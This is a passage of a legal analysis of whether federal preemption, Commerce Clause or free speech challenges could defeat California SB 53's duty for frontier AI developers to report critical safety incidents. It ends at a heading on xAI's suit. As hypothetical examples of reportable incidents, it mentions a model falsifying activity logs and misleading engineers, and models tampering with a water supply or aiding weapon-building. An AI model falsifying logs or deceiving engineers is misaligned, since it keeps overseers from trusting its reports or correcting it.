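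The executive order, as published in the Federal Register, instructs federal officials and does not regulate AI developers. It cites no statute that gives the President power over developers, and it states that it is not intended to create rights that a party could enforce in court.

An executive order can displace state law when the President has authority over the order's subject. In 1974, the Supreme Court held that an order on labor relations in the federal workforce overrode Virginia's libel law in a dispute over a union newsletter. The President runs that workforce but has no comparable authority over how private companies report accidents to states.

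### Preemption needs power from Congress

A valid federal regulation preempts state law as fully as a statute does, which is why the Coast Guard's tanker rules overrode Washington's in *Locke*. But the agency must have authority over the subject.

The leading case is *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The FCC had set rules for how telephone companies wrote off the cost of their equipment and told states to use the same rules when setting local rates, arguing that different state rules would frustrate its national policy. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because Congress had reserved local service to the states. It held that an agency has no power to act, let alone to preempt, until Congress confers that power.

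The FCC lost on a similar point in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019). It had repealed its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, and it had also barred states from adopting their own. To justify the repeal, it had placed broadband in a legal category over which it has little regulatory power. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld most of the repeal but struck down the blanket ban on state rules, because an agency can't keep states out of an area it has no authority to regulate.

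California then defended its own net neutrality law on this ground, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit refused to block it. That decision binds the federal trial courts in California, where a developer would most likely sue over SB 53.

### What the FCC has done

Section 6 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, tells the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, to open a proceeding on whether the agency should create its own "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI and override conflicting state laws. He does not have to act until the Commerce Department publishes its overdue list of state laws, but he could start sooner. At a trade show in January, he compared the planned work to the light regulation of the early internet and complained that a start-up cannot "hire 50 lawyers just to deploy a product", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CES2026* (2026). FedScoop quoted him promising a proceeding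 and saying, "We're open-minded on where that goes."

No such proceeding appears to have opened by early December 2026. If one did open, the FCC would only be deciding whether to adopt a standard.

The agency raised state AI laws in an earlier inquiry, which began in September 2025 and mainly concerned state and local obstacles to building telephone and internet lines. It asked whether it should eventually examine state limits on AI in the same way. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS, a trade association for competitive network companies, supported the inquiry. INCOMPAS was concerned about state limits on using AI to manage networks, prevent fraud or automate permits, which do not include incident reporting requirements.

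Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, objected. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) quotes their warning that the FCC could not claim such power "unless it was prepared to regulate the entire economy". California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, signed the letter.

### Which statute could support an FCC standard?

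The inquiry relied on Section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets the FCC preempt state rules that prohibit a company from providing telecommunications service or have the effect of doing so. Having to report a dangerous malfunction to OES does not stop anyone from running a telephone network. Section 253 also preserves state requirements that protect public safety and treat competitors evenly.

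The FCC also has a residual power to regulate communications by wire and radio, but courts let it use that power only to support a task that Congress has specifically assigned. Frontier models are probably closest to what the Communications Act calls "information services", the category in which the FCC had placed broadband before it lost *Mozilla*.

That case also offers the agency some help, because the court accepted a provision on barriers to market entry as the basis for a rule requiring internet providers to disclose their practices. The FCC could argue that a patchwork of AI laws is such a barrier, which would fit Carr's remark about start-ups. But the provision concerns entrepreneurs and small businesses, and SB 53 fines only large developers. The court also upheld the disclosure rule while striking down the ban on state rules, so the power to require disclosure does not include the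 power to exclude the states.

The FCC already requires telephone companies to report major network outages, and since 2022 state agencies have been able to apply for access to those reports. If the FCC ever wrote an AI standard, it could copy that arrangement and answer California's main objection to a federal channel, which is that the state might never learn of an incident.

### The same standard could preempt state law or satisfy it

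An FCC reporting standard could preempt the state reporting duty in SB 53, or OES could designate the standard under the equivalence clause and let developers use it to meet that duty.

| What the FCC does | Effect on the duty to report to OES | Could OES designate the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts a binding rule, within its power, that bars extra state reporting | The rule displaces the duty | Designation would serve no purpose |
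| Adopts a binding rule that leaves state reporting alone | Developers owe both reports | Yes, if it passes California's test |
| Adopts a binding rule, but a court strikes down the part aimed at states | Developers owe both reports | Yes, if it passes California's test |
| Publishes voluntary guidance | None | Yes, if it passes California's test |

Courts would decide whether the standard preempts state law, based on the power Congress gave the FCC and how the FCC's text uses that power. OES would be the first to judge whether the standard's content qualifies it for designation. The third row describes what happened to the disclosure rule in *Mozilla*.

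A standard modeled on internet disclosure rules would probably fail California's test. It might require public disclosure of how a model works but no report after an accident, and its purpose might be uniformity rather than reducing catastrophic risk.

If the FCC did write a proper incident standard and claimed that it preempted SB 53, OES could designate the standard while the two governments litigated the claim. Developers could then file one report without waiting for a ruling, and California would not have to concede that the FCC was right. In the meantime, the state would not receive its own copy of the reports unless the FCC agreed to share them.

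### The FTC's theory about deceptive answers

The order gave the FTC until 11 March 2026 to explain when the ban on deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act preempts state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs. On 1 July the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

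The FTC argues that AI companies have represented, expressly or by implication, that their systems try to give users the best answer possible. On this view, a company that secretly steers answers toward another goal, such as an ideological one, deceives its customers. Section 5 would override a state law that required such steering, because the law would require deception. Wanting to comply with state law would not be a defense, but a company could avoid liability by prominently telling users what its model aims to do. The FTC gives Colorado's AI Act as an example of such a state law. Its announcement describes that kind of law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme" (FTC, 2026).

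The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the commission to rescind the proposal. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), filed on 31 July, argues that only Congress can preempt state AI laws and that a policy statement cannot. It adds that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, so a company that ignored a state AI law would be more likely to deceive them than one that complied. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) agreed that companies should answer for misleading claims about their models, but told the FTC that its statement contained errors "in both reasoning and law".

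Even the International Center for Law & Economics, which wants uniform federal policy, told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to also comply with the FTC Act. It noted that courts have never read the act as occupying the whole field of consumer protection, which the states regulate alongside the commission.

A policy statement announces how an agency intends to use its power, and courts do not have to treat it as law. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, pointed out before the proposal appeared that the FTC had brought consumer protection cases about AI but seemed to have no decisions on their merits. The agency therefore had no settled law on AI to summarize, unlike when it wrote its well-known statements on unfairness and deception. Jung (2026), a lawyer at TechFreedom, argued in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* that the commission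 would have to issue a formal rule to preempt state authority over AI. Congress has made such rules unusually slow for the FTC to adopt.

The commission has not finished the statement. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* reported in September that the commission had given no date for a final version, and Broadband Breakfast still called the statement "proposed" on 29 November.

### Does the theory reach incident reports?

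Even a final and binding version would not cover SB 53's reporting duty, because the theory concerns what a model tells its users. When Alder reports to OES that its model falsified activity logs, the report goes to a government office and does not change what the model tells users. The report is also truthful, so a law against deception is a poor fit for it.

The FTC could also make a broader argument, that some state laws are obstacles to federal policy because they pressure developers to alter outputs. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) suggests the commission might take this position, but the firm also thinks transparency laws can arguably coexist with truthful disclosures to users. A developer that wanted fewer reportable incidents would try to make its model less likely to hurt people or mislead the company's engineers.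 Neither change requires the model to give false answers to factual questions.

Alder would come closer to a conflict if it promised customers never to tell anyone how they used its model and then described a customer's misuse to OES. It could prevent this by stating in its terms that it makes reports the law requires, as many companies do.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that federal law may require more disclosure from AI developers. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct* reported in September that he had said the FTC's power to act against companies that hide data breaches could also apply to AI developers. If he is right, Section 5 might one day penalize a developer for failing to disclose an incident that SB 53 requires it to report.

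### The government's best argument: a deliberate federal choice

The government has a stronger argument outside these two proceedings, which is that state reporting obstructs a federal objective.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver hurt in a 1987 Honda sued because the car had no airbag. Federal rules had let manufacturers choose among several safety devices so that the industry would introduce them gradually and learn which worked best. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that a state-law duty to install airbags would defeat that plan.

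The preemption argument for AI would rest on the October 2026 practices for AI agents, which invite companies to share control incidents with three federal agencies. The government could claim that it chose a voluntary system because companies share more openly when no regulator can fine them. A mandatory state report, with penalties of up to $1 million, might make their lawyers cautious about what they wrote to anyone.

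That is a reasonable policy argument, but *Geier* involved a binding regulation that the Transportation Department adopted under a statute requiring it to set vehicle safety standards. Congress has not asked the three agencies to decide how AI developers should report accidents, and the agencies' practices are not binding. The Supreme Court has also been wary of weaker federal claims. In 2002 it held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on boats did not prevent injured people from suing over the lack of guards. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) it gave no weight to a preface in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared that its drug-labeling rules preempted state lawsuits.

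CIRCIA would be a better basis for preemption, because Congress passed it specifically to require cyber incident reports and its rule will be binding. But CIRCIA lets a state use the federal reports for regulation if the state accepts them in place of the reports it requires itself. Congress would have had no reason to write that provision if it had meant to abolish state reporting.

Obstacle preemption has also lost support on the Court. In *Garcia*, Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch wrote that the Court should abandon it.

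### National security

The best precedent on foreign affairs is about a California disclosure law. In 1999 California required insurers operating there to publish details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, many of them to victims of the Holocaust. The President had made agreements with Germany and other countries that steered claims to a voluntary international process. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down the law 5–4 because it interfered with the President's gentler approach.

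The parallel between *Garamendi* and SB 53 is a concern for California, but SB 53 does not conflict with executive agreements like those in *Garamendi*. The Court in that case relied on a long history of presidents settling claims with foreign governments, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) it refused to let a presidential memorandum override state law without such a basis. To use *Garamendi*, the federal government would need an international agreement that covered AI incidents and that state reporting disrupted. A general argument that AI matters to national security would not be enough.

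California asks for only four simple items, so the report discloses little. But its description of the incident could reveal classified information, for instance if a model failed while working on a military project. Federal secrecy law would then forbid Alder from including those details, and California could not penalize the omission. That would justify withholding part of one report. Classification rules cover information that the government owns, produces or controls, so they would seldom apply to an accident in a company's own commercial systems.

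The Defense Production Act may give the government a firmer statutory basis than anything the order mentions. The Commerce Department relied on the act's information-gathering power in 2024 when it proposed quarterly reports from AI developers, and might try to use the same power to demand incident reports. That would normally add a federal report without removing the state one. The act also protects companies from penalties for actions that result from complying with an order under it, so if Commerce ordered Alder to keep an incident secret, that protection could block California's fine. However, a power to collect information probably does not include a power to silence the company that supplies it.

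### Federal contractors

Courts sometimes set aside state law that interferes with federal procurement. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash because he could not open the escape hatch. The Supreme Court ruled that a state could not hold the manufacturer liable for a design the military had approved in reasonably precise terms, as long as the equipment matched the design and the manufacturer had warned the military of dangers it knew about.

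A reporting duty does not require changes to a federal design. Alder could build exactly what the Defense Department ordered and still report any malfunction to OES. A conflict would arise only if the contract prohibited the report, and in that case SB 53 already gives the contract priority.

The argument matters more in New York and Illinois, which have no such exception, so a developer with that kind of contract would need a court to hold that federal law displaced the state duty. A clause forbidding contractors from reporting any incident to any state, including accidents unrelated to the contract, would be much harder to defend, because the President's power over procurement comes from a statute meant to make federal purchasing economical and efficient.

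### Can California punish a breach of a federal standard?

SB 53's equivalence clause raises the opposite problem, because it makes a developer's breach of a designated federal standard a violation of state law. The developer could argue that enforcing a federal standard is the federal government's responsibility.

A federal agency's best case for overriding state reporting would be *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001). Patients who said bone screws had injured them sued a consultant, alleging that it had lied to the FDA to get the screws onto the market. The Supreme Court rejected the claims, reasoning that the relationship between a federal agency and the companies it regulates is federal in character and that the FDA has its own ways of punishing fraud. State lawsuits would interfere with the agency's judgment about when to use them, and might lead companies to submit large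 amounts of unnecessary paperwork.

*Arizona v. United States* (2012) also helps the developer. Arizona had made it a state crime to break certain federal registration rules for foreigners. The Court held that Congress had taken over the whole field of registration, so even a state penalty that matched federal law was invalid.

Outside such fields, states may often enforce duties that run parallel to federal ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), another medical device case, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed state damages claims based on duties that matched federal requirements. In 2008, the California Supreme Court likewise let shoppers sue grocers over artificially colored salmon under a state law that copied federal labeling rules. *Kansas v. Garcia* also supports California, because the U.S. Supreme Court held that an overlap between state and federal law is not a conflict.

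The closest decision is the Ninth Circuit's in *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013). A patient paralyzed after using a pain pump claimed that the manufacturer had learned of the danger and failed to tell the FDA. The court let the claim proceed under Arizona law because the state duty paralleled the federal one. The Eighth Circuit had rejected similar claims in 2010. Arizona's highest court later held that state law contained no such duty, which weakened the basis for *Stengel*. California would not have that problem because SB 53 expressly creates the state duty.

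Three features of a case would probably decide the outcome, and the first is the Attorney General's accusation against the developer. A claim that Alder reported on day 12 instead of day 10 resembles *Stengel*, because a court can compare two dates. A claim that Alder lied in its federal report is much closer to *Buckman*, because the federal office may have its own view of whether it was misled.

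The second question is whether Congress reserved enforcement to federal officials, as it largely did in the drug and device laws at issue in *Buckman*. California's position would be weaker if the designated standard came from a statute with a similar provision, and OES could check for one before designating the standard.

The third question is whether the federal standard is binding. If Alder had opted into voluntary guidance, California's enforcement could not disrupt federal penalties, because there would be none. On this point, a voluntary standard would be safer for California to enforce, though it is less useful to the state in most other ways.

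California would still have a remedy if a court blocked this use of the clause, because a developer that misses the federal standard loses the clause's protection. If Alder missed the federal deadline and sent nothing to OES by day 15, the Attorney General could sue over the missing state report and leave enforcement of the federal deadline to federal officials.

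## The interstate commerce challenge

Because no federal law displaces SB 53, a challenger has to argue that the Constitution itself forbids the state's reporting duty. The executive order's first ground for suing states is such an argument. It relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state laws that courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce among the states. The limit applies even when Congress has passed no law.

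Congress could end the commerce challenge by expressly allowing states to require AI incident reports. If it instead barred states from requiring them, the challenge would be unnecessary because federal law would preempt the state requirements.

### What the pork case left of the doctrine

The leading modern case is the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in, wherever the pigs lived. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere, and producers estimated that compliance would raise farm-level costs by 9.2 percent. Five justices voted to uphold the dismissal of the producers' suit.

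The Court left intact the rule against discrimination, which it called the "very core" of the doctrine. A state may not protect its own businesses by burdening competitors from other states. The pork producers conceded that California's law treated in-state and out-of-state producers alike.

They argued instead that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule. The producers relied on three older decisions against state controls on milk, liquor and beer prices, and the majority read all three as cases about protectionism. It acknowledged that courts must still sometimes decide where one state's authority ends and another's begins. In a footnote, it distinguished *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which a plurality objected to an Illinois takeover law that directly regulated transactions wholly outside Illinois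 between people with no connection to the state.

The remaining test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which concerned an Arizona order requiring cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there. Under *Pike*, a court upholds an evenhanded law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The court may also consider whether the state could serve its interest equally well with less effect on other states.

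*Ross* split the Court on this test. Four justices found that the producers had not alleged a substantial burden, which a challenger must show before a court weighs burdens against benefits. The other five thought they had, but one of them, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, agreed with Justices Gorsuch and Thomas that a court could not weigh the producers' costs against Californians' moral and health interests, so the challenge failed.

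A developer could still bring a *Pike* claim against SB 53 without alleging discrimination, but it would have to prove a substantial burden. In upholding California's pork law, the Supreme Court majority said earlier cases had left the "courtroom door open" to challenges over nondiscriminatory burdens. Chief Justice John Roberts also pointed out that most of the justices agreed *Pike* can reach such laws, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant*. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) therefore seems to go too far in concluding that future challengers must allege discrimination before a court will weigh burdens and benefits.

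### The best case against SB 53

A developer trains a frontier model once and releases it to the whole country, so any state that regulates development affects every other state. A Yale Journal on Regulation blog post contrasts this with pork production. Farmers can build new pens for pigs destined for California, but no company can afford a separate training run to comply with each state's laws.

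SB 53's reporting duty is also broad. A developer must report "any critical safety incident pertaining to one or more of its frontier models," and the law does not require the incident, the victim or the developer to have any connection with California. If a Texas company trained a model in Texas and used it only in its own laboratory there, and the model injured a technician, then under a literal reading of SB 53 the company would have to report the injury to OES within 15 days.

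Other states could do the same. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), one of the three price cases, the Court said judges should consider what would happen if many or every state adopted a similar law. New York and Illinois have already added shorter deadlines and separate reporting offices. If every state required reports, a developer could have to file 50 for one accident, most of them in states where nothing had happened, and California alone could fine it up to $1 million for a missed report.

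The argument about training runs is much weaker against incident reporting than against a law that changes how a model behaves. Alder can report to OES without retraining a model or changing the product it sells in Ohio. The case against the reporting duty therefore depends on the duty's geographical reach and the cost of reporting.

### Does the duty discriminate?

A discrimination claim would almost certainly fail. SB 53 applies the same deadline, form and penalty to a developer in Texas as to one in San Francisco. Some of the largest developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have their headquarters in California, so much of the cost falls on the state's own companies. Only companies above the $500 million revenue threshold face fines, wherever they are based.

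### Incidents outside California

The Ninth Circuit has blocked California laws for regulating conduct in other states. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), it struck down a rule that made California residents pay artists a royalty when they resold art out of state. In *Daniels Sharpsmart v. Smith* (2018), it stopped state officials from penalizing a company for how it disposed of California medical waste elsewhere. Both decisions came before *Ross*, which may have weakened them.

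Some courts have continued to limit state regulation of out-of-state conduct since then. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025), the Eighth Circuit blocked a Minnesota law against excessive price increases on generic drugs because it controlled the price of sales outside Minnesota. American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a legal memo for an industry group, relies on the ruling to argue that a law that does not distinguish between conduct inside and outside the state may be unconstitutional when applied outside. Also in 2025, a federal trial court in Sacramento barred California from applying its law on drug patent settlements to agreements made outside the state.

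SB 53's reporting duty fits that description, but it controls much less than the laws in those cases. Those laws regulated what companies charged, whom they paid, how they disposed of waste or which settlements they could make. In *Edgar*, an Illinois official could block a nationwide takeover. Under California's duty, a developer can train, sell and repair its model as it likes, as long as it reports certain accidents to OES.

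States already ask companies for information about events elsewhere. In *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld a California tax method that required multinational groups to report on their worldwide operations. The Court rejected, among other arguments, a complaint about the cost of compiling the information.

The closest recent ruling concerns climate disclosure. Two California laws require large companies that do business in the state to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, including those outside California, and their climate-related financial risks. Business groups sued, and in February 2025 a federal court in Los Angeles dismissed their commerce claim, while a free speech claim continued. A trial court's ruling does not bind other judges, but it suggests that a state can require disclosures about worldwide activity from companies that do business there.

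SB 53 lacks the limit that made the climate laws easier to defend, because its text does not require that a developer do business in California. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review, *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, defends state AI laws partly on the ground that they "do not purport to regulate conduct occurring wholly outside the state". That may be true of most of them, but it is not true of SB 53's reporting duty as written.

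The Texas laboratory is therefore the challengers' best example, but an unlikely one, because few companies would spend enough to train a frontier model and then not offer it in California, the most populous state. If a court found it unconstitutional to apply SB 53 to such a laboratory, it could forbid that application and leave the rest of the law in place, because the severability provision covers invalid "applications" as well as invalid provisions. Developers with offices or customers in California would still have to report.

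Limiting the duty to incidents that happen in California would be the harder remedy because some incidents, unlike injuries, have no obvious location. Alder's falsified logs, for example, might be stored in Oregon while the engineers who read them worked in San Francisco. The Legislature could avoid that problem by copying the geographical limit in New York's act.

### What a report costs

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not give the number of covered companies or the cost per report in its final analysis of the bill, so an estimate requires assumptions.

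The form has only four items. If lawyers and engineers spend 100 hours on each report at $500 an hour, a report would cost $50,000, and a company with two incidents a year would spend $100,000.

Most of the cost probably comes earlier, when a company must decide which events qualify. Engineers may see many cases of odd behavior and have to judge whether any of them was deception that materially increased catastrophic risk. If a developer employed two specialists for this work at $400,000 each, its total annual cost would be $900,000. Ten large developers would together spend $9 million a year. The number of developers is a guess based partly on the six companies that signed the White House Accord.

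That is less than 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the biggest companies. Some of the spending would happen anyway, because large developers' published frameworks must already cover incident response.

The same assumptions can be used to estimate the cost of 50 separate state forms. If each of the other 49 states required another 20 hours of work per incident, two incidents a year would add $980,000. The company's total would be about $1.9 million, still less than 0.4 percent of $500 million. These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but even then the cost would be small compared with the 9.2 percent increase that the pork producers alleged, which four justices found insufficient.

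The estimate leaves out fines and mistakes. According to the committee's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that the state could impose a $1 million penalty for a "possible paperwork error". They also complained that developers might not know all the facts within 15 days, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. SB 53 lets developers amend a report, which partly addresses the complaint about time. It gives them no set period to correct violations, though the penalty for a minor error could be far below the maximum. The cost of reporting would be a greater burden for smaller frontier developers, but they do not face the fines.

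Conflicting state rules would be a more serious burden than repeated ones. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law requiring curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones and a truck could not use both at once. The three existing reporting duties do not conflict in that way, but a conflict could arise if one state required immediate publication of an incident and another required secrecy. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Ross* did not decide how courts should treat conflicting state requirements.

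### What California gains

The California Legislature found in SB 53 that timely reports keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and let government monitor and respond to them. It also found that companies' voluntary disclosures were not consistent enough to protect the public (AGORA's copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The benefit of a report is clearest when the incident happens in California, because the state's emergency services may have to respond. Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. That reasoning is a weaker basis for requiring a report about an injury in Texas.

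California's best reply starts from the challengers' own premise that a developer sells the same model everywhere. If so, a fault that injures someone in Texas probably exists in the copies that Californians use, so the state has a local reason to learn about it before it injures someone in California. This reply would not cover a model that nobody uses in California.

There is little evidence yet that the reports prevent harm. OES's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, and it may contain too few incidents to show much. *Pike* refers to "putative" benefits, so a state does not have to prove that its law has already worked. A year with few reports would also give challengers little evidence of a burden, because the duty would have cost companies little.

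Five of the nine justices who decided *Ross* would probably reject a *Pike* challenge to this duty. Justices Gorsuch and Thomas doubted that courts should weigh such interests at all, and Justice Barrett might say that lawyers' fees and earlier warnings of danger cannot be compared. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan accepted weighing in principle but thought even the pork producers had not alleged a substantial burden.

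### Does the equivalence clause help?

Part of the *Pike* test is whether a state could achieve its aim with less effect on interstate activity. California could argue that the clause already provides for a less burdensome alternative.

That argument has little force while OES has not designated a standard. A court would weigh the current burden on developers, and the clause does not yet relieve any of them from filing a report. Because designation is discretionary, developers cannot count on relief later either.

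For now, though, the clause has little duplication to remove, because no federal law requires developers to report the full range of incidents that SB 53 covers. SB 53 does overlap with New York and Illinois requirements, but the clause does not let OES accept reports filed in those states in place of its own.

A challenger could use the clause against the state. By accepting a standard that sends reports only to a federal office, California admits that it can sometimes do without its own copy. The challenger could then ask why OES needs a separate filing when New York already has the same facts and may share them. California could answer that it would accept only a substantially equivalent standard and cannot control whether New York shares anything. It could strengthen that answer by accepting a copy of the New York report whenever it contained the four required items, although this would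 save companies only some drafting.

The clause better supports the narrower argument that California isn't trying to favor its own companies, since a state with that aim would have little reason to let a uniform federal standard replace its own. But if OES later refused a federal standard that met every condition, the clause would hurt California's defense, because the state would be requiring duplicate reporting that its own law treats as unnecessary.

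### Where commentators disagree

Critics of state AI laws mostly object to states controlling how AI is developed. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argue that Congress should govern the national AI market and states should police harmful uses within their borders. Incident reporting doesn't fit neatly into either category because it concerns developers but applies mainly after harm has occurred. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* says more cautiously that state laws "may in some cases" violate the doctrine.

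*The Obstruction Doctrine* (Frazier 2026), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, proposes a new principle against state laws that obstruct a national approach to AI. Frazier says the principle connects more than a century of Supreme Court decisions. A court would have to accept a principle that he acknowledges has had no name until now, and reconcile it with the "extreme caution" that *Ross* urged.

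The states' defenders have the better reading of current law. The Harvard essay argues that variation between states is not a constitutional injury and that challengers need concrete evidence of an excessive burden. It points out that online companies can now adapt their services to each state, whereas in 1997 a federal court struck down a New York internet law because publishers could not tell where their readers were. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the Texas Law Review's online edition, similarly argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether companies can locate their users. A developer does not need to locate its users to file a report with OES.

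Some industry assessments come close to this view. According to a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, based on a panel of appellate lawyers, the doctrine "leaves significant room for states to regulate". The law firm Manatt, in *The Coming AI Preemption War*, thinks that *Pike* favors challengers in theory but often favors states in practice, because judges defer to plausible public safety aims. The firm warns companies against pausing California compliance work in the hope of a quick ruling. California voters approved the pork law in November 2018, and the Supreme Court did not decide the challenge until May 2023, even though the case never went to trial.

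## The free speech challenge to compelled incident reports

The First Amendment protects a company's right not to speak as well as its right to speak. A developer could therefore sue on the ground that SB 53 forces it to write incident reports. Trump alluded to this claim in the executive order when he referred to state laws that unconstitutionally make developers "disclose or report" information. Unlike the interstate commerce challenge, this one would survive an act of Congress allowing states to require the reports.

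The law firm Manatt expected the Justice Department to argue that a model's outputs are expressive speech and that a state may not force companies to change them. Like the FTC's theory about deceptive answers, this argument has little bearing on incident reports, which do not change what a model tells users. The relevant claim is that the developer has a right not to speak.

### Three levels of review

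Courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to laws that compel opinions or other noncommercial speech, and states seldom win under it. The state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and it must use a less restrictive measure if one would work.

Commercial speech has less protection. The usual test, called intermediate scrutiny, comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on advertising that encouraged people to use more electricity. The state must show that its interest is substantial and that the law directly advances that interest and is not more extensive than necessary.

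The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers to disclose that. When a state makes a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, the requirement only has to be reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.

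The two easier tests apply only if the speech is commercial. Courts usually define commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a transaction. In close cases they consider whether it is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. An incident report refers to a particular product, but it is not an advertisement and no company files one to make money. A challenger would probably start by arguing that these reports are not commercial speech.

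### Two California laws about online content

In 2022 California required social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million to report to the Attorney General twice a year. Each company had to state whether its terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference, provide any definitions, and give figures on the posts it had flagged. X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued. The trial court applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law.

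The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) reasoned that the reports would make companies reveal their opinions on contested political questions, in categories the state had chosen. California replied that it only wanted transparency, and Smith asked, "transparency into what?" He applied strict scrutiny, which California had not tried to satisfy. He suggested that a narrower rule could, for example, have companies disclose whether they moderated certain categories without having to define them.

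The panel did not decide whether California could require companies to file their terms of service and describe generally how they enforce them. The parties settled in February 2025, and a court permanently barred the state from enforcing the provisions on the listed categories.

A few weeks before the X Corp. ruling, the Ninth Circuit rejected a different kind of report in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024). California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required online businesses to assess in writing whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. In a passage quoted by AEI, the court objected that the requirement "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State". It upheld the injunction against the assessments and sent the rest of the case back to the trial court, which blocked the whole act in March 2025. California appealed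 again.

The NetChoice ruling is a warning for SB 53 because the court objected to the required assessments even though they were confidential. Businesses had to hand them over only if the Attorney General asked, and the public could not obtain them from the state. But the court's objection was that businesses had to assess the risk of children seeing disfavored speech. It acknowledged that a duty to measure other risks and disclose them to the government might not be a problem.

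Most critical safety incidents endanger people regardless of what anyone reads, as when a model tampers with a water supply. A challenger might have a stronger free speech argument against having to report that a model had helped someone build a biological weapon, because the model would have done the damage by providing information.

### The climate cases

The most useful decision for SB 53 came on 9 November 2026, in the litigation over California's two climate disclosure laws. SB 253, on greenhouse gas emissions, applies to companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, and SB 261, on climate-related financial risks, applies to those above $500 million. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

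The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups asked the courts to block both laws while their suit continued, but a trial judge refused. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit agreed with the judge about some of the required information and disagreed about the rest.

The court allowed California to require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that these disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets". Because the disclosures are factual, concern the company's own activities, and don't require anyone to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy, the court treated them as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. It did not decide whether *Zauderer* would also apply.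 It credited studies that found emissions fell by roughly 7 to 8 percent under similar rules.

The majority, however, considered reports on emissions by suppliers and customers too loosely connected to the reporting company's own business to be commercial speech, and held that the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny. SB 261 failed for a different reason. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected that companies would have to predict legislation, litigation and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should influence their strategy.

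The decision is preliminary, and the panel was divided. Judge Mark Bennett, who had also sat on the panel in the X Corp. case, would have blocked all of SB 253. He argued in his dissent that emissions figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*. Companies still had to file their first reports on direct emissions by 10 November. The parties had until about 23 November to ask for a rehearing, and the Supreme Court could also take the case.

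### xAI's suit over training data

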